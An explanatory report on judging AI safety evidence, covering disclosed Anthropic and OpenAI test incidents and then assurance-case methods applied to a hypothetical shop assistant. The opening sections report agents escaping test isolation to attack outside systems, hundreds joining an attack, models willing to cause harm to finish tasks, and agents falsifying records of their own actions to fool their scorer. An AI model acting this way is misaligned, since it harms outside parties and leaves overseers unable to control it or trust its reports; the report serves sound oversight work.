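Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its security tests. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the scan misses few such incidents. By the zero-failure calculation used for clean tests, a scan that missed half of them would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Earlier searches had already found these four, so they may also have been easier to find than others.

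Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it said had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements about what they believed.

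The case of the research model shows that a single run can be misleading. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped unprompted, though it cautioned against drawing conclusions from three cases. When its researchers later restarted that model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. For an initial eight weeks, the agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and allows employees to share confidential information.

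### OpenAI's missed alerts

OpenAI published its own technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's tests had a different weakness from Anthropic's. The agents found and used previously unknown flaws in the software around them, even though nobody had left the internet connection open.

On 27 June, an OpenAI security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert on 5 July led them to discover a serious compromise of an internal service. They took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were on the public internet again the next day, but OpenAI did not notice until 19 July. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

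Wijk and colleagues can't confirm OpenAI's account of the missed alerts. OpenAI asked the outside team to look at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the team's remit. The account therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is probably accurate, because a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes, but it may not include all of them.

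The activity the outside team examined involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible.

The team also found that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the alterations the team saw were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the program that scored them. But an investigator who trusts such a transcript may reconstruct events that never happened. The developer should keep a second record, such as network logs, where the system under test can't reach it, and compare the two.

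### What a single case can prove

One case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, so the first incident disproved "Models in our tests can't reach outside systems", however many runs had gone as planned. A case can also expose a faulty procedure. The decision of 27 June showed that an alert could reach the right people at OpenAI and still not stop a test, a flaw that counting successful alerts would not have revealed.

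A claim about rates is much harder to refute with a single incident. If version 3.2 gives one customer dangerous advice, the retailer can no longer say that it never does. But a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 requests allows for nearly 100 failures in a month of ten million requests, so one failure is no evidence against it.

No one can calculate a useful failure rate from the disclosed incidents. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search is about one in 23,500. Seven of the 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, a rate nearly 3,000 times lower for almost the same events. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. A meaningful rate would require the number of runs in which the model had an open connection and a reason to use it. Even that rate would not apply to a model working as a shop assistant, because the models in these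 incidents were instructed to break into something and ran without the usual security safeguards.

An experiment based on an incident can measure how often a behaviour occurs, but only under the conditions it recreates. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

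Disclosed cases are also a selected sample, because a developer that never searches for incidents has none to disclose. Anthropic found its incidents by searching for them after a competitor's disclosure. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation.

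Suppose the retailer is choosing between a developer that has disclosed four incidents and one that has disclosed none. These counts alone are no reason to prefer the second developer. The retailer should ask both how many records they searched, how they checked that the search could find a known incident, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated the search. If the second developer has never searched, the absence of disclosures is very weak evidence that no incidents occurred.

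## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

By now the retailer could have lineage records, a test report, a system card and perhaps an outside review for version 3.2. It can use an assurance case to set out what it may conclude from them about its own customers, which none of these documents states. An assurance case presents a claim and the reasoning that leads to it from the evidence. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) quotes the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, which calls an assurance case a "reasoned, auditable artefact" and requires it to include explicit assumptions. When the claim concerns safety, engineers usually call the document a safety case.

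### The parts of a case

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the assurance case approach to a British committee on workplace safety in the 1970s. The committee found that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many rules were out of date soon after they took effect. Britain therefore began requiring operators to assess their own risks and explain why their controls were adequate.

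Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle at the top holds the main claim, or "goal". Below it, a "strategy" explains how the author divides the goal, for example by type of dangerous answer. The author keeps dividing goals until each can be supported by a "solution", a circle that refers to an item of evidence. Boxes at the side hold the context ("requests in English"), the assumptions ("the refund tool stays disconnected") and the justifications for choices such as the pass mark. A small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. The drawing lets a critic point to the exact step that seems wrong, though it adds no evidence.

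*Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) stresses the context in particular, because nobody can assure a goal in every context. For example, a plane is not safe for an untrained civilian to fly, however well it is built.

### AMLAS: claims for each stage of development

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides ready-made argument patterns in GSN, because someone writing an assurance case from scratch can easily forget a branch of the argument. The method, developed at the University of York, has six stages, and the developer fills in a pattern at each one.

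| Stage | What the developer has to argue | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The learned component meets the safety requirements that fall to it, in a stated environment | The assistant must give safe product advice, while a separate program blocks large refunds |
| Requirements | Concrete requirements for the model capture those needs, and the model meets them | It never describes two products that react dangerously as safe to mix |
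| Data | The data for development, testing and verification are sufficient | The suppliers' leaflets are accurate, and the tests include enough long conversations |
| Learning | The developer trained and selected the model by a sound process | A log explains the choice of version 3.2 over other candidates |
| Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that its developers have not seen | It passes fresh prompts |
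| Deployment | The model still performs as required inside the complete system | It passes again with the customer-facing instructions, tools and filters |

Much of the difficulty lies in the second stage. Engineers may want a car to recognise pedestrians "in their correct position", but the model's requirement has to be measurable. In one example, Hawkins and colleagues turn this into a rule that the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent too large in any dimension. The developer then has to justify this translation as well as the test result.

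The method sets requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of data. A kidney-failure model from Google DeepMind had high reported accuracy, but 93.6 percent of the patients in its training data were male. A balance requirement would have exposed this before anyone looked at the model's accuracy. The team that collects the verification data should also try to break the model, and should keep the data secret from the developers so that they can't train the model to pass those cases.

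*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking and counts 34 items of safety evidence that the process produces. That is a lot of work for one component, and the component's safety case still depends on the assumption that engineers gave it the right safety requirements. A safety case for the whole car has to support that assumption.

AMLAS fits the shop assistant less well. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, especially classifiers. For road signs, a tester can list 43 types, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, then look for gaps among the 16,856 combinations. Nobody can list everything a customer might write. The six claims are still a useful checklist for the assistant, but its developer will find completeness much harder to argue.

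### Assurance 2.0: could a bad system have passed?

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets stricter rules for the steps between claims. Wherever possible, the smaller claims, if true, should guarantee the larger one. This usually requires a "side claim" that states the conditions for the step. For example, a test is sound if the judge and the procedure are sound and the testers examined the right software, provided that nothing else could have spoiled the test. That last condition is the side claim, and it needs its own evidence.

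They apply this to a report of successful tests. An analyst who places the report directly beneath the claim that the system is reliable combines two steps. The first establishes that the system passed N tests. The second infers reliability from that fact, using a statistical model whose assumptions must hold. For the assistant, separating the steps makes it clear that the dispute is over what judge 4's 3,000 passes imply, since nobody disputes that judge 4 returned them.

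"Passed N tests" also turns out to be too vague. If failures along the way don't count, almost any system will eventually pass N tests. Bloomfield and Rushby replace the phrase with N successive uses without a failure, and no other failures. They found the problem by asking whether the evidence could also be true of an unreliable system. One measure of how well evidence e separates a claim c from its opposite is:

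weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. To calculate it for the assistant, the retailer has to choose a specific rival to the claim:

| Claim | Rival | Chance of 3,000 passes under each | Weight |
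|---|---|---|---|
| Fails once in 100,000 requests | Fails once in 500 | 97 and 0.2 percent | 0.99 |
| Fails once in 100,000 requests | Fails once in 10,000 | 97 and 74 percent | 0.13 |
| Gives safe answers in Polish | Gives dangerous answers in Polish | 100 and 100 percent, with judge 4 | 0 |

Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high" to calculated weights. The comparison is useful even without numbers, since a manager who asks whether a bad assistant would also have passed will notice the problem with judge 4 once someone describes it.

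A defeater is a specific reason for doubt, and there are two main kinds. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, as judge 4's flaw does. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a transcript in which version 3.2 tells a customer to mix bleach and descaler. Authors should look for both kinds at every step and record what they find. They can also ask a separate team to write a "countercase", an argument that the system is unsafe, which can succeed with only one strong defeater.

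Before anyone relies on the case, the people who wrote it must show that each defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it openly as a small remaining risk. The aim is an argument that no credible new information would overturn. Nobody can be sure that the search for defeaters found them all, so the quality of the people searching matters at least as much as the method.

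### Building the case for the assistant

The developer first proposes "version 3.2 is safe" as the top claim. No test result could contradict this, because it specifies no failure, users or period. A better top claim is the one suggested at the start, that from January to June version 3.2 discloses another customer's data or gives dangerous product advice in fewer than one in 100,000 English requests.

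The developer's evidence is the clean test, but 42 of the 3,000 prompts timed out, and judge 4 did not properly assess the 240 answers in Polish. If none of the timeouts were in Polish, 2,718 English answers remain. By the zero-failure bound, they support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 900, which is too weak to support the claim of 1 in 100,000.

Suppose judge 4's instructions also mentioned only product advice. The test would then provide no evidence about whether the assistant discloses customers' data, so that part of the claim would need a separate test. The testers had disconnected the refund tool, so the claim can cover only an assistant without it.

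The most serious defeater is that testers wrote the prompts to provoke bad answers, while most customers ask innocent questions. Assuming judge 4 is reliable in English, the developer can therefore claim only that version 3.2 without the refund tool gives dangerous advice less than once in about 900 times on English prompts like those in the test. This could help in choosing between versions, but it does not establish a maximum failure rate among customers.

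The retailer can repair the argument with a different test. It draws 3,000 first messages at random from those that English-speaking customers recently sent to its clerks, and gives each to version 3.2 with the same instructions the system will have when it serves customers. Experts read every answer, which takes about 50 hours at a minute each. If they find no dangerous advice, the limit on the rate of dangerous answers to first messages is 1 in 1,000. Because the test covers only first messages, clerks will handle the rest of each conversation.

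The bleach leaflet is still a problem. If one message in 100 concerns cleaning products, the sample contains only about 30 of them, too few to show that version 3.2 did not learn the leaflet's error. The retailer decides to send such questions to a clerk as well, using a filter that will miss some. Kläs and colleagues have a formula for inputs that slip outside the tested range. Since nobody has tested the system on them, it assumes that every one ends in failure:

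failure probability ≤ t(1 − q) + q

Here t is the limit from the test and q is the share of requests outside its range. With t at 1 in 1,000 and a cautious estimate for q of 1 in 2,000, the limit becomes about 1 in 670. The top claim now reads: "Until 31 March, when version 3.2 answers a customer's first message in English, without the refund tool and with the cleaning-product filter on, it gives dangerous product advice in fewer than 1 in 650 answers." The retailer supports it as follows:

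| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Customers meet the system that the experts tested | Hashes of the instructions and settings, and repeated reference tests of the model | Someone connects a tool or edits the instructions |
| All 3,000 answers were free of dangerous advice | The complete log and the experts' verdicts | The experts missed a danger, or someone left out a run |
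| The sample represents future first messages | The record of the random draw | Customers write differently to a machine than to a clerk |
| At most 1 in 2,000 answered messages is about cleaning products | A check of the filter on past messages | A new product has a name that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Nothing else could undermine the result | A review by people outside the project | The reviewers find another defeater |

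This argument is far better than the original, but the claim is weak. At a million such messages a month, it allows about 1,500 dangerous answers, too many for a retailer to accept from an assistant working alone. The case could reasonably support a trial in which clerks read each answer before it goes out. Those answers would also provide evidence for a stronger claim, although a claim of 1 in 100,000 would require a much better filter and about 300,000 answers without a failure.

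### How doubt accumulates

The limit in the top claim depends on the sample being representative. Suppose an assessor has a belief of 0.95 that the limit holds if the sample is representative, and a belief of 0.90 that it is. (A 95 percent confidence bound doesn't justify the first belief by itself, as the example of the 1,000 assistants showed.) The probability that the limit holds is:

P(limit) = P(limit | representative) × 0.90 + P(limit | not representative) × 0.10

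The first part is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The second part could add up to 0.10, because an unrepresentative sample may still give the right answer by luck, but the evidence guarantees none of it, so the assessor can count on only 0.855.

The calculation also indicates where more work would help. Enough extra messages to raise 0.95 to 0.99 would lift the guaranteed figure to 0.891. Better evidence that the messages are representative, raising 0.90 to 0.98, would lift it to 0.931.

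Confidence in an argument falls quickly as the argument gets longer. If each of the five smaller claims has a probability of 0.95, and nobody knows how their errors are related, only a 0.75 probability that all five are true is guaranteed, because the five doubts of 0.05 can add up to 0.25. If the claims were independent, multiplying their probabilities would give 0.77.

### The dispute over numbers

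In a 2016 report that became the basis of a 2017 journal article, Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in an argument. Five used Bayesian networks, which link claims through conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, which distinguish disbelief from lack of knowledge, and one used weighted averages.

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. Most of the inventors had presented an example with a plausible result but had not tested whether their method led to good decisions. When Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs of these examples, they found implausible results for nine of the methods. In one example, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on whether engineers had listed all its hazards. When confidence in the list fell from 99.9 percent to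 0.01 percent, calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent. With other methods, calculated confidence could stay high despite a hopeless claim if there were many strong ones. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should recommend such methods for approving critical systems without further validation.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that reviewers should check the logic first and calculate confidence only once the argument is sound. A reviewer would then reject a hazard list with 0.01 percent confidence before any calculation. Their method also multiplies the result by the confidence in the side claim, so a poor hazard list would reduce the total to almost zero.

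They no longer recommend their earlier methods, multiplying confidences or adding doubts, for general use. Both methods produce very low figures for a large argument, whatever its structure. The new method uses a different formula for each kind of step. If testing gives 95 percent confidence in a claim and an independent analysis gives 90 percent, the claim fails only if both miss the same problem, so the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. But if the assessor is only 90 percent confident that the two methods are independent and sufficient, overall confidence falls to about 89.5 percent, which is less than the 95 percent that testing alone seemed to give.

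The formula used to combine confidence estimates can affect the result more than the evidence does. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers a plan to withdraw an AI system within a week if it makes new cyberattacks possible. Developers would have to detect the attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline, and the estimated confidence in these steps was 48, 81 and 56 percent. Because all three must succeed in turn, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the figures and get about 22 percent. Adding up the doubts about each step leaves zero confidence, a plain average gives 62 percent, and treating the steps as independent safeguards gives 96 percent. A developer who wanted approval could pick the formula that gives 96 percent, and a hurried reader might not notice. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate such figures to create an illusion of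 rigour.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples fairly well. But they offer only worked examples, some with numbers they admit they made up, whereas Graydon and Holloway had asked for controlled experiments or historical studies. The figures therefore seem more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether 85.5 percent is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby also treat calculation as secondary to checking the logic and searching for defeaters.

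### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and it exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the official Nimrod Review (2009) in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

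Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The work became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

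*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes what went wrong with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. The air force left the manufacturers to write it. The crews and engineers who used the aircraft took no part, and few knew it existed. About 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled when officials signed off the safety case during a slide presentation. Haddon-Cave also warns that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) can encourage authors to work backwards from the goal "the system is safe", and recalls diagrams that were yards long.

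Nimrod is strong evidence that an organisation can complete a safety case and still miss an obvious danger. It is much weaker evidence against safety cases in general, because the same organisation might have completed any other safety document just as carelessly. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted shorter "Risk Cases", written in-house with the people who operate the equipment. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009).

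An AI developer that has already announced a launch date faces a similar temptation. Its staff may look for evidence that supports launching, and a long, well-drawn assurance case could make their conclusion more convincing without making it more accurate.

### Independent challenge and live evidence

The obvious remedy is to have someone else challenge the argument. Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that projects often have people with the skills to write a case but nobody able to challenge it. The retailer could give a clerk and an outside tester a week to write a rebuttal of the assistant's assurance case, and have them report to someone with no stake in the launch date. The clerk would probably know that customers write differently to a machine than to a person.

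Reviewers can challenge an assurance case effectively only if they can follow its argument. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that cases can run to hundreds of pages, so reviewers have to search for the argument and may check only the presentation. The paper tries using language models as reviewers, which could reduce the work. But a model can miss a bad argument as easily as judge 4 missed a bad answer, so the retailer should first test the model on cases with deliberate mistakes.

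Authors can also dismiss a good objection too easily. *Defeater Cards* proposes a record for each defeater, with its possible impact, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for including or dismissing it. If the developer had written "judge 4 may not understand Polish: dismissed, because it is a recent model", a reviewer could see at once that the reason was weak.

Live links to evidence help keep an assurance case current when nobody reopens it. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues built software that collects results from automated tests and from model and dataset documents, and attaches them to the claims they support. With the lineage records described earlier, similar software could mark the assistant's top claim as unsupported as soon as anyone connected the refund tool. But fetching a new score every night doesn't establish whether the score still measures the right thing. After the discovery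 about Polish, an automatic link to judge 4's results would have kept showing a perfect record until a person intervened.

### Use in AI, and whether cases help

British regulators have turned the lessons of Nimrod into guidance. The Military Aviation Authority's manual on air safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls, and the nuclear regulator ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Safety cases*, has an appendix on them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases have spread to cars that use machine learning, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI systems, and a growing body of work recommends them for the most capable AI models.

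Some of the published AI examples are still demonstrations. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues illustrate their tool with a case study in finance. The cyberattack example comes from a safety case by Goemans and colleagues, which includes a defeater against the claim that monitoring detects every new attack within a day. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that Goemans and colleagues don't say whether anyone will resolve the defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. That omission is tolerable in an example, but a developer about to release a model would have to decide which to do.

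Anthropic's risk reports are closer to real decisions because they give evidence for a conclusion about the company's own models. METR's criticism of the staff survey in the February 2026 report works like an undercutting defeater, because it weakened the support for the conclusion without showing that it was false.

Little is known about whether assurance cases lead to better decisions. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) found almost no research that evaluates the approach as a whole, and called the evidence for its value "poor". The main study of effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on interviews with practitioners, who tend to like the method. Reports of successful projects amount to detailed anecdotes. Some critics think the money would be better spent on following strict technical standards written for each industry.

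Habli and colleagues work at York, where researchers developed GSN and AMLAS, so they have little reason to understate the evidence. They note that nobody has shown whether most other safety practices work either, because the effects are very hard to measure. They list further obstacles to evaluating safety cases, including a lack of public examples, data that cannot be shared and too little funding. Researchers could still run a small experiment by giving the assistant's records to several panels, arranging them as an assurance case for half of the panels, and counting how many panels in each group notice judge 4's flaw before approving the launch.
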